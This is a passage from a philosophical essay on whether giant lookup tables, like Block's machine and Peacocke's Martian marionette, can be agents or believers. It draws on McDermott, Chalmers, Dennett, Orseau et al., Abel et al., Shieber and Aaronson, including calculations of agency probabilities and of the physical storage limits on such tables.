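The third and fifth rows end with the same reading but have different actions, because the robot would be in different squares. The table gets this right without the note that the program needed.

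McDermott proves that a model of Aunt Bertha can be turned into a table in the same way. He treats the model as a loop that reads a remark, reacts to it using a knowledge base of what she believes, and updates the knowledge base. A running limit on the time left ensures that the unrolling ends. If the program makes random choices, the compiler makes them in advance. The table also stores the time at which to type each character of a reply, because Bertha ought to take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The knowledge base starts with facts such as the name of her husband, Herb. The compiler writes "Herb" into every reply that calls for it and discards the knowledge base.

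No actors wrote this table, so it seems to satisfy the second rule. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless" and asks which one makes the program stop being intelligent. Its abilities stay the same throughout, so if the original had doctoral-level mathematical ability, the table does too. He concludes that if the program has mental states, so does the table, or at least that nobody can dismiss the table without argument. He doesn't credit most possible tables with a psychology, because they produce gibberish.

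If McDermott is right, a table made from an agent's program can be an agent even on the standard theory, because the table's current state would amount to a belief and a desire and would cause its next movement. His proof leaves out much that matters to agency. It ignores Bertha's long-term goals, because she has set them aside for an hour of typing, and he avoids robots because their tables would be vastly larger and harder to specify. Still, the method does not seem to require a program without goals. A compiler could also make a table from the program of a robot that compares several plans before it moves, as long as the robot's inputs and running time were finite.

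### Same behaviour, same beliefs?

The challenge to name the step at which intelligence disappears is weaker than it looks. A man can go bald one hair at a time without any single hair making the difference. We can also identify what changes for each reply. Up to some point in the transformation, the machine works the reply out after hearing the remark, and from then on the reply is already stored. A half-transformed vacuum cleaner looks up its first action and calculates its second. Someone who thinks this difference matters can say that the thinking disappears one reply at a time.

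A more serious difficulty is that when programmers call a compiler's transformation "meaning-preserving", they mean only that the new program gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes two machines that always output zero. One does nothing else, while the other first calculates at length whether a given number is prime. A good compiler could turn the second machine's program into the first's by deleting the useless calculation. The behaviour would stay the same, but the machine would no longer be testing for primes. McDermott therefore needs some reason to think that beliefs, unlike prime testing, would survive such transformations.

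McDermott imagines a critic who says that the transformation replaces real thinking with mere dispositions to respond, which would be enough for a mind only if behaviourism were true. Philosophers gave up behaviourism partly because nobody could spell out a belief as a list of dispositions, since the list never ended and kept mentioning other mental states. McDermott replies that for a one-hour conversation the list is finite, so each belief the program could have corresponds to a vast but limited set of facts about what it would say. "We are in behaviorist heaven", he writes. The small robot's belief that it is in square B, for example, corresponds to its having sensed a clean floor at the first step and to the actions in the two rows that follow.

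This answers one objection to behaviourism, but a complete list of the dispositions that go with a belief doesn't show that the belief consists of them. Block designed his machine as a counterexample to that kind of claim, so McDermott can't assume it when arguing against him. The table also doesn't mark those two rows as belonging together, and we can't pick them out without the deleted column.

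In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block had already allowed for a table derived from a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha. McDermott shows how to derive such a table without programmers choosing the replies, but this doesn't answer Block's complaint about elementary processing.

### What happens to the program's parts

Chalmers gives a more exact account of what the transformation might destroy. He asks when a physical system implements a computation, meaning that it really carries it out. For a finite-state machine, he requires a mapping from the system's physical states to the machine's states. Whenever the system is in a given state and receives a given input, it must reliably produce the right output and move to a state that maps onto the machine's correct next state. This must hold for every transition in the machine's rules, including those that never come up on a particular run.

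The table does well by this standard. The small program has two states, "in A" and "in B". If we count the table as "in A" at the start and after a dirty reading, and as "in B" after a clean one, it makes all the program's transitions until its two steps run out. Chalmers shows that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every finite-state machine with that behaviour, once it is given a record of all its inputs and a dial that can be set to extra starting states. Functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, would hardly differ from behaviourism by this standard.

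McDermott could welcome this result, but Chalmers finds it troubling. He concludes that finite-state machines are the wrong way to describe a mind because they treat each state as an undivided whole. He proposes *combinatorial-state automata* instead, in which a state is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. A rule for each component determines its next value from the input and the current values of the components. A system that implements the automaton needs a separate physical part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values.

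Suppose the small robot keeps a second note of how many times it has sucked, so that it can stop when its bag is full. After one reading, the position could in principle be A or B and the count 0 or 1, which gives four combinations. If an engineer changed only the position, the program would carry on from the new combination. The table has only two states at this stage, because the robot is in B with a count of 0 after "clean" and in A with a count of 1 after "dirty". No single reading leaves the robot in B with a count of 1, so the engineer has no row to move it to.

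Independent parts matter to agency because the standard theory explains an action by a belief and a desire together. Someone who believes that the fridge is in the kitchen will go there if she is hungry, but with the same belief she may stay away if she is on a diet. A table made from her mind would have only a position in a history, with no separate belief to combine with different desires. If Chalmers's kind of organisation is necessary for beliefs and desires, the table has neither and is an agent only in a looser sense.

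Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, also uses a gradual transformation. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with little demons that play the same causal role. One demon then takes over from two neighbours, and so on, until a single demon maintains the whole pattern of interaction, perhaps by altering marks on paper. Chalmers thinks the mind survives because this pattern does. McDermott's transformation preserves the replies but removes the pattern, so one can accept Chalmers's argument and reject McDermott's. Chalmers allows that Block's tables may have the right behaviour but no mind.

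Chalmers admits that his definition has gaps. Requiring a distinct physical region for each component seems too strict, because computers with virtual memory move the same item of data from place to place. But without that requirement or a similar one, "the robot's position" could be any collection of whole histories, and the table would qualify. The definition also accepts some enormous systems that it should exclude, in which every component stores a copy of all the previous components and the latest input. Such a system with three components triples in size at every step. Chalmers thinks a further condition should exclude these systems, perhaps that one uniform mechanism must produce each kind of transition, but he doesn't work it out.

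Chalmers has some reason to leave this question open, since no such system could physically exist. But the table for Aunt Bertha couldn't exist either, so physically impossible systems are fair examples in this debate. A defender of McDermott could redesign the table to have the required components. Chalmers explains well what an ordinary table lacks, but he has not yet given a definition that excludes every machine resembling one.

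### When the deliberation happens

The thinking may happen earlier, while the compiler builds the table. To fill in an entry, the compiler has to determine what Bertha would say to a given remark, how long she would take and what she would believe afterwards. It is hard to see how it could do this without much the same computation as the program performs. If running the program is thinking, the transformation contains Bertha's thoughts about every conversation she could have, nearly all of which will never happen. The rules the compiler follows may be mindless, but on the same assumption that doesn't rule out thinking, because a processor running the original program also follows mindless instructions.

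McDermott excluded the actors' table because it recorded the thoughts of beings with mental states. But his third rule allows that the program has mental states too, in which case his own table records the program's thoughts, and his reason for excluding the actors' table would also apply to his own. He can't easily reply that the compiler only manipulates a description of the program and never runs it, because a similar doubt could arise about any computational model of a person. That reply resembles Block's doubt that working out someone's thoughts from a manual amounts to thinking them.

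Some people have accepted that the table is a recording but drawn the opposite conclusion from McDermott's. In *Re*, a mailing-list post, More (1997) endorses a correspondent's suggestion that the table is a conduit to the person or program that produced it, and that the mind belongs to that person or program. If the same applies to agency, the program would be the agent and the table its instrument.

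McDermott's best defence is probably that the actors were other people, whereas the program is an earlier form of the table itself. A robot could work out all its choices on Monday night, replace its program with the resulting table, and follow the table on Tuesday. Like the sailor with her plan for each alarm, it wouldn't be passing on anyone else's decisions.

The sailor, though, still wants to save her ship when the alarm sounds, while the robot has deleted whatever represented its goals. Its table may well include rows in which it changes its plans on hearing bad news, but it worked those rows out on Monday too. So whether it acts on Tuesday depends on whether an agent's purposes must be present when it moves or need only have shaped the movement beforehand. Suppose someone copies the finished table into a second robot, which has never deliberated about anything. The second robot looks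 more like Ted's rigged gun than like the sailor, yet on Tuesday the two robots are the same in every part.

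## The view that an agent is anything best predicted as one

Daniel Dennett holds that anything we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent really does have beliefs and desires. To predict something this way, we suppose that it wants certain things and will do whatever is likely to get them. This works equally well for two robots that follow the same table, even if only one of them ever deliberated. Dennett's criterion doesn't depend on how the thing works inside or where it came from, so it seems to count a good enough lookup table as an agent.

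### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you work out its future from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what its designer meant it to, so you can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. When something is too complicated for either method, you can take the intentional stance. You treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. As a rule, you assume it believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available.

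Such predictions are rarely exact, but they rule out a lot. A chess player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. If you know only that your opponent understands the game and wants to win, you can ignore most of the others.

Dennett's "perverse claim" is that there is nothing more to being a true believer than being reliably predictable by this strategy. Applying this claim about believers to agents takes a short further step, because the strategy attributes beliefs and desires together and predicts actions from them. The standard theory of action also requires beliefs and desires to *cause* the action. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has already found a causal power. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a crowd because of the belief it produces in passers-by, and the colour of the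 lettering matters much less.

The view does not count every predictable object as an agent, though it may seem to. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict correctly that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because this description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict without it. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

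But whether we gain anything by treating something as an agent seems to depend on how clever we are. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. They wouldn't need to think of us as having beliefs, just as an engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat as having them. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by him or by another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

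*Real Patterns* gives a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if you send it dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, you can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. For Dennett, data contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. You can't make every picture count as a pattern by giving each one a short name, because a system that could name every possible picture would need names up to 900 bits long.

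His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A big enough arrangement of cells could play chess. You could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps, or you could work out White's best move and expect the program to play it. You can do the second in your head, but it is less reliable, because the program may play badly or a stray cell may break it.

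Dennett accepts that two different patterns can be equally real. Two people who know Ella might attribute somewhat different beliefs to her and make different predictions about some of her most important choices, yet be right about as often as each other. He thinks there need be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

### Why a thermostat barely qualifies

Dennett considers a thermostat about the simplest thing worth discussing as a believer. At most, it believes that something is too far one way or the other. We might grant it half a dozen more specific beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of a room or a boiler. If you connected the same mechanism to a different sensor and switch, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

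Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear to hear people say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the system could do without being rebuilt, until we can hardly imagine it working anywhere but in a building that needs heating. At that point we say it has beliefs about heat. Dennett finds very large differences of degree along the way, but no "magic moment".

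Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a different test, which he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Calling them all attempts to get food tells us something that the chemistry leaves out. A thermostat has one mechanism that explains everything it does, so talk of its wants adds nothing. A complete table meets the condition better than a thermostat does. It also has a single mechanism, which finds a row and performs the action stored there, but a table full of gibberish has the same one, so the mechanism doesn't explain why all of one table's movements lead to clean floors and another's achieve nothing.

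### What the view implies for a complete table

The vacuum cleaner's table has 1,364 rows, each with one of three possible actions. Specifying one of three actions takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so listing the actions for every row takes about 2,162 bits. At most about one table of this size in a million can be described in a way that saves 20 bits or more, because there are too few shorter strings of bits to describe the rest. The vacuum cleaner's table is one of the exceptions, since a single sentence about wanting clean squares covers every row. So by Dennett's standard, the rows contain a real pattern.

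This doesn't yet make the robot much of an agent. The rule "suck if the square is dirty, otherwise move to the other one" is just as short, never fails, and makes no reference to wants. The robot is in much the same position as the thermostat.

Block's conversational table, by contrast, is easier to predict as an agent. If you know Aunt Bertha's opinions and what she wants from the conversation, you can quickly predict the gist of many of her replies, and nobody has a comparably short rule that connects the letters typed with the letters returned. Someone with a copy of the tape could predict every reply perfectly with almost no effort, but the tape is equivalent to the dot-by-dot list, and a reader who only looked up replies would miss the same kind of pattern as the Martians. The table is also hard to use for anything else, because its replies about winters in Winnipeg suit only a world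 that has winters and Winnipeg in it. If being predictable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs, the table has beliefs.

Dennett does not expect a believer to work like a lookup table inside. He says that his criterion puts "a severe constraint" on a believer's internal constitution because of combinatorial explosion. Making a system handle ten percent more inputs, or recognise ten percent more words, tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain has somehow avoided this, since it is compact, fast and able to learn almost without limit. Dennett infers that it must represent things in some economical and extensible way, perhaps one resembling a language.

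Dennett insists, however, that this is an empirical hypothesis. He considers it beyond doubt that people's behaviour contains the pattern we describe in terms of belief and desire. He thinks it probable, but not obvious, that a matching pattern in the brain produces that behaviour, and someone can doubt this second claim without doubting the first. A complete table would have the pattern in its behaviour but no matching pattern inside, so Dennett's constraint describes what we should expect to find in a believer, but isn't part of what makes something a believer.

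### Navigators and Oscar Wilde

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) replies to critics who raised giant lookup tables that storing solutions in advance is one of the most intelligent things an agent can do. A navigator goes to sea with the hard trigonometry already done and the answers in a book of tables, and looking up her position there shows foresight. Similarly, if we learned that Oscar Wilde lay awake most nights inventing replies to remarks people might make and indexing them in his memory, we might admire him less, but the jokes would still be his. Dennett concludes that if a contestant in Turing's test turned out to be using a giant table, we should still suspect an intelligent agent at work, although inspecting the machine might leave us unsure "who the intelligent agent was".

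This claim is weaker than the one in *True Believers*, which treats the predictable system itself as the believer. On this claim, the intelligent agent may be whoever did the thinking beforehand, which is close to Block's own verdict that the intelligence belongs to the programmers. The examples don't settle whether the machine is like Wilde or only like his index of jokes, because Wilde, the navigator and the sailor with her plan for each alarm still have purposes when they use what they have stored.

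Dennett admits that a table of clever replies could logically have come about by accident, but he thinks this possibility is unimportant. He compares it to physicists finding something that attracted iron without having the internal alignment that magnets have. Much of their physics would be wrong, which would matter far more than whether to call the thing a magnet. He says that in our world, only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass Turing's test.

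That attitude is reasonable for someone trying to explain the minds that exist. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable as one, which sounds like an account of what belief is. If the claim is only a generalisation about our world, we can't use it to decide whether a table that our world doesn't contain would be a believer.

### Agents and devices as rival hypotheses

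In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y, one of each per step, and compares two families of hypotheses about the system. A *device* hypothesis d is a rule that gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. Under an *agent* hypothesis, the system has a goal, written as a utility function u that scores histories. The system usually takes one of the best actions for that goal in its environment, but makes mistakes at some rate ε.

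To find how probable a family makes the recorded outputs, the observer averages over its members, giving each a weight w:

M_device = Σ w_d × P(y | x, d)

M_agent = Σ w_u × P(y | x, u)

If she considers the two families equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | history) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

"Agent" and "device" refer to kinds of description, not kinds of machinery. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. It only reacts, but a mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. A falling stone is better described by Newton's laws, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start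 heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

For their experiments, they built a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right. In the device family, each move depends on the triangle's last move and on which of six possibilities is in the cell ahead. This makes 24 contexts, each with its own probabilities. The agent family has four goals, one for each balloon.

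A small case shows how the calculation works. Suppose that the triangle has just moved right and now moves right five more times through empty cells, arriving at the red balloon. The other three balloons are directly behind it. The device family begins with no preference among the four moves and learns as it goes, so it gives the five moves probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8. Their product is 1/56, or 0.0179. For an agent that wants the red balloon, every move was the best one available, and averaging (1 − ε)⁵ over all error rates from 0 to 1 gives 1/6. For each of the other goals, every move was one of three mistakes, which gives (1/3)⁵ × 1/6 = 1/1,458. The average over the four goals is 0.0422, so:

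P(agent | history) = 0.0422 / (0.0422 + 0.0179) ≈ 0.70

If the red balloon had also been behind the triangle, the agent family's figure would have been only 1/1,458 and the probability of an agent about 0.04, even though the triangle would have made the same five moves.

Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each family's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

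| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explained as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changes target on the way, if agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
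| The same route, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + e^(11.31 − 18.16)), or about 0.999. For the random moves it is about 0.08, although neither family explains them well. An agent is still more probable for the clumsy route to the blue balloon, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a device would be unlikely to get there.

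The results depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. She attributes the route with a change of target to an agent if she allows for changes of mind, and otherwise to a device. Orseau and colleagues say the triangle that turns at walls stops looking like an agent once one sees that a simple reactive rule explains its movement. But none of their four goals is to avoid walls, so they never compared that goal with the rule.

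They also discuss including every computable device, each with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. Some of these devices contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can be described as a device using at most a fixed number of extra bits. They could avoid this by penalising devices that take a long time to run. However, the agent family's planning time isn't penalised, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily.

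The formula does not depend on anything inside the system, so a planner and a complete table with the same policy receive the same score, however long the observer watches them. The list of rows accurately describes how the table works and belongs to the device family, but it is so long that weighting by length would give it almost no influence. If a simple goal could explain the policy but no short reactive rule could, the observer could become nearly certain that the table was an agent, and opening the machine wouldn't change her calculation. Dennett can accept this result, but it is exactly what Block objects to.

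A memorised responder could also score well as long as nobody tested its weak spots. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, raises a related difficulty for Dennett. Suppose you notice a rabbit on a walk, give no sign of it and soon forget it. You believed there was a rabbit, and would have said so if you had met a hunter, but nothing you did reveals that belief. An interpreter therefore has to know what you *would* have done. That knowledge would expose the memorised responder but not the complete table, which matches the planner in every situation that could arise within its time limit.

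### Agency relative to a frame of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on the observer's choices is unavoidable, because any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments that the paper calls arbitrary. It starts from four conditions for agency, based largely on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, and argues that applying each one requires such a commitment.

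An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of her or as part of the world. We can also draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and the choice may change its optimal policy. For a machine with a lookup table, we could draw the boundary around the search procedure alone or, as McDermott does, around both the procedure and the table.

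The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird's wingbeats originate in the bird, but when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall's fall originates in the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues rely on a causal method for discovering agents, and the method's results depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the model contains only the robot's percepts, rows and movements, the method might identify the robot as the source of its actions, but adding the designer's choice of rows might change the result to the designer.

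A third requirement is that an agent has a goal, but this is too easy to satisfy. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees wants to do so, or that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's question of whether attributing the goal is *useful*.

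Finally, the system must adapt. If any change in output counts as adaptation, a policy that assigns one action to each input adapts whenever a new input leads to a different action. If we treat the whole policy as one fixed function, it never adapts, because the same input always gets the same action. A complete table is such a policy, so by this argument whether it adapts depends on the frame.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame to future work. Their argument is most convincing about goals, because behaviour leaves too many possibilities open, and less so about adaptation. In every frame, the table responds to its inputs and never changes its entries. People disagree only about which of these facts to call adaptation, and could settle this by using a separate word for each. Nobody has yet offered a way to convert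 judgements of agency between frames either, whereas physicists can convert a speed measured from a train into one measured from the platform.

It may also be too strong to call the choice of frame arbitrary. Abel and colleagues ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive power might be one. That would bring them back to Dennett's position that we choose the stance but not how well it works.

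### The Martian marionette

Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) describes a case meant to show that predictive success isn't enough. As Byrne reports it, a computer on Mars controls The Body, a human body without a brain. The computer has a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do given each past history and present stimulus, so The Body behaves exactly as a person would in all circumstances. Peacocke calls it "a Martian marionette" and says it has no beliefs or desires.

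The Body and its computer amount to a complete lookup table with arms and legs. No test of the system's behaviour could count against treating it as an agent, so anyone who agrees with Peacocke must conclude that something can be predictable as an agent without being one.

Byrne thinks the Martians are a distraction. If their intentions mattered to the verdict, an interpreter would have to know whether thinking beings were controlling her subject before she could credit it with beliefs. She might never finish checking, because the Martians might themselves be the marionettes of Venusians, and the Venusians of Plutonians. Byrne therefore imagines the computer shrunk to the size of a brain and placed inside The Body's skull. He thinks this should not affect our opinion of The Body's mental life, and he considers Peacocke's verdict debatable anyway.

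Moving the computer into the skull helps Dennett, because some of the example's force comes from the remote control. It is natural to deny that a puppet acts when something on another planet is moving it. That is compatible with counting the body and the computer together as an agent, which depends on where we draw the boundary. Once the computer is in the skull, the only thing left to object to is the list of conditionals, and someone who accepts Block's verdict on his machine will object to that just as much.

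Another reply is to let the interpreter look inside. Byrne says that if discovering that someone is a hollow shell would make us withdraw our belief that he has a mind, we can tell the interpreter about such facts. Beliefs would still be whatever the best-informed interpreter would attribute. But good prediction would no longer be sufficient, and someone would have to explain which inner facts disqualify a system and why. Dennett doesn't want this amendment because he thinks the interpreter doesn't need to look inside anyone's head.

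Dennett could instead accept that The Body has beliefs. If you had known it for years and then learned about the list, you would still arrange dinner on Friday by telling it the time and place, and you would expect it to come because it wants to see you. Knowing about the list gives you no other practical way to predict what it will do. Peacocke can agree that you would go on treating it *as if* it had beliefs. Dennett thinks that sorting real believers from things we merely treat as believers is an endless task, or one that can be finished only by decree. That is a fair challenge to someone who can't explain the difference, but Peacocke has an explanation, which is that the computer works from a list.

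The marionette is a less convincing case of borrowed agency than Ted's rigged gun. The Body comes to dinner because a typical human being would, though the Martians may have no interest in dinner. Their purposes explain why they built the computer but don't help much in predicting what The Body will do on Friday. The desires that do help don't belong to the Martians or to any particular human being. Dennett can attribute them to The Body, but Peacocke has to say that nobody has them.

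## The argument from size: why no complete table could exist

Block's machine and Peacocke's Martian computer both work from a finite list, but a finite list can still be too long to exist. Even the vacuum cleaner's table grows quickly. With 4 possible percepts at every step, it has 1,364 rows for 5 steps and about 1.5 trillion for 20. If the robot takes one step a second and cleans for eight hours, its table needs about 10^17,339 rows. The smallest space that physics seems to allow for a single bit is a Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across, and the observable universe contains about 2 × 10^185 of these. Even if each row took up only one Planck volume, the table would fill the universe after 307 steps, or about five minutes.

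Nobody would build this table, because the one with 4 rows produces the same movements. The huge number is the size of one way of writing the policy down, and it is a poor measure of how hard the policy is to carry out. There is no similarly obvious way to shrink a table for conversation.

### Counting conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block estimates the number of possible hour-long conversations. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word English sentences. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these make sense and that an hour's test would take about 100 of them. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500 strings. The tree-searcher stores fewer entries because it needs only one reply for each history of the judge's remarks. If the judge supplies 50 of the 100 sentences, that is about 10^750 replies, still far too many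 to store.

McDermott estimates how many different remarks a judge could type. With 95 characters to choose from, there are about 7.3 × 10^988 possible remarks of 500 characters, but nearly all are gibberish. He therefore restricts each remark to 85 words, mostly from the 10,000 most common, with a few invented words and some punctuation. He roughly estimates that this leaves 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks, so the first turn alone would need more branches than the universe has Planck volumes. He puts the whole tree, with about 50 exchanges, at 10^17,500 nodes. Multiplying his own figures gives about 10^18,376, but the difference hardly matters to his argument.

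Block's estimate is much lower than McDermott's mainly because he leaves out sentences that make no sense. But his machine also has to answer a judge who talks nonsense, so McDermott's figure is closer to the size it would need.

### How long could a memorising machine last?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber starts with the largest store that physics allows and works out how long a machine that only recites stored answers could keep up a conversation. His first answer, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), was less than a minute. He refined it in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014).

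English carries about 1 bit of information per character, which means that the number of likely texts doubles with each extra character. At 5 characters a word and 200 words a minute, a judge produces β = 16.67 bits a second. After t seconds, there are therefore about 2^(βt) things the judge could have said. A store of radius r holds αr³ bits, where α depends on how densely it packs them. If the machine needs at least one bit for each thing the judge could have said, then

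2^(βt) ≤ αr³

and so

t ≤ log₂(αr³) / β

In the most generous case, Shieber assumes a store the size of the universe with one bit in every Planck volume, which holds about 5 × 10^183 bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, so at 16.67 bits per second the table could cover 36.6 seconds of conversation.

Because of the logarithm, more storage barely helps. Doubling the store adds one bit to the numerator, which raises the limit by 0.06 seconds. If the universe were ten times older and its radius ten times larger, the limit would rise only to 37.2 seconds. Shieber also considers that he may have underestimated the universe's capacity by a thousand orders of magnitude, in which case the machine would last about four minutes.

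A store as big as the universe would be no use anyway, since an answer near its edge would take billions of years to arrive. If a signal travelling at the speed of light has to get from the edge to the centre before the test ends, the store's radius r in light-seconds can't exceed the test's length t in seconds. Setting r equal to t gives t = log₂(αt³) / β, so t = 27.1. This limit no longer depends on the size or age of the universe.

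| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| As large as light-speed signals allow, same density | 27.1 seconds |
| As large as light-speed signals allow, capacity limited by surface area | 18.1 seconds |
| Size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

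The row about surface area is based on work in quantum gravity, according to which the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume.

In a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber describes the limit as "no more than a few seconds" and says he assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics. Only the last row gives a limit that short, and it depends on a storage density that engineers may well improve. Even 27 seconds, however, would allow only a short conversation.

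A machine could store the answers to a few particular questions, so passing one test proves little. Shieber's reply relies on the judge being unpredictable. If the judge picks k conversations at random, a machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has a probability below e^(−k/16) of doing well in at least three-quarters of them. That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Storing only half of the possible conversations hardly helps the machine, because halving the table saves just one bit, enough for another 0.06 seconds of conversation.

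These limits apply to a machine that needs a separate entry for each conversation, but not to a memorised responder. If the responder has a good measure of nearness, its store need not grow in the same way.

### Is logical possibility enough?

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition, which has to hold whatever the laws of physics are. A critic could say that the definition is a law of human psychology, which only has to hold in worlds like ours. Block answers that the amount of information a space can hold depends on the laws of physics. He imagines a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit into a space the size of a head and creatures the size of electrons could record them. Humans could live there with their psychology unchanged, so the machine would be a counterexample even to the psychological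 law.

Block adds that contemporary physics doesn't rule out infinitely divisible matter. Shieber says that this wouldn't help, because the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter divides. But he accepts Block's main reply, which doesn't depend on the physics. He agrees that the machine is conceivable, and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He claims instead that in our universe, a machine that passes is overwhelmingly likely not to be reciting, so Block's example gives us no practical reason to distrust the test. He allows that some other argument against the test might succeed.

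Block also looks for ways to make the machine smaller, such as limiting the judge to Basic English, which has only 850 words. If this cut the number of sensible sentences from 10^15 to 10^5, an hour's test would still allow 10^500 strings. Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

The same dispute arises over agency. Someone who defines an agent as anything able to act appropriately in every situation can't dismiss the table as too big to build, because the definition covers conceivable machines as well as real ones. But the table's size is relevant to someone judging whether a particular robot is an agent. If the robot has coped for an hour with whatever people said and did to it, it almost certainly isn't consulting a complete table, because that table would be too big to build.

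### Polynomial and exponential costs

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth matters to philosophy as well as to engineering. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the time or memory it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2^n does. When n is 10, n² is 100 and 2^n is 1,024. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30. Aaronson compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

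He thinks this distinction is more useful than two others. The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of the technology, and the difference between finite and infinite is too coarse to capture things we care about, such as whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. The lookup table, for example, is finite, so a computer could in principle run it. Any proof that machines are incapable of human conversation would therefore have to consider the computing resources the conversation would require.

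Perhaps every program that could hold such a conversation would be about as wasteful as the table. Aaronson discusses this possibility and finds no compelling evidence for it. Even if it were true, he sees little hope of proving it with present mathematics. (Language models, which converse at length and are far smaller than a list of the sentences they can receive, have since made it hard to believe.)

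In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, someone follows rules for producing Chinese replies without understanding the language. Many people have responded, Aaronson says, that Searle tempts us to imagine something as simple as a giant table. They argue that to hold these conversations, a program small enough to exist would need representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, just as we would expect of a mind.

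Aaronson finds this reply very interesting, but he points out a strange consequence. Two programs could behave identically, but only one would be sentient, *because* it was efficient. He is reluctant to take a position on that.

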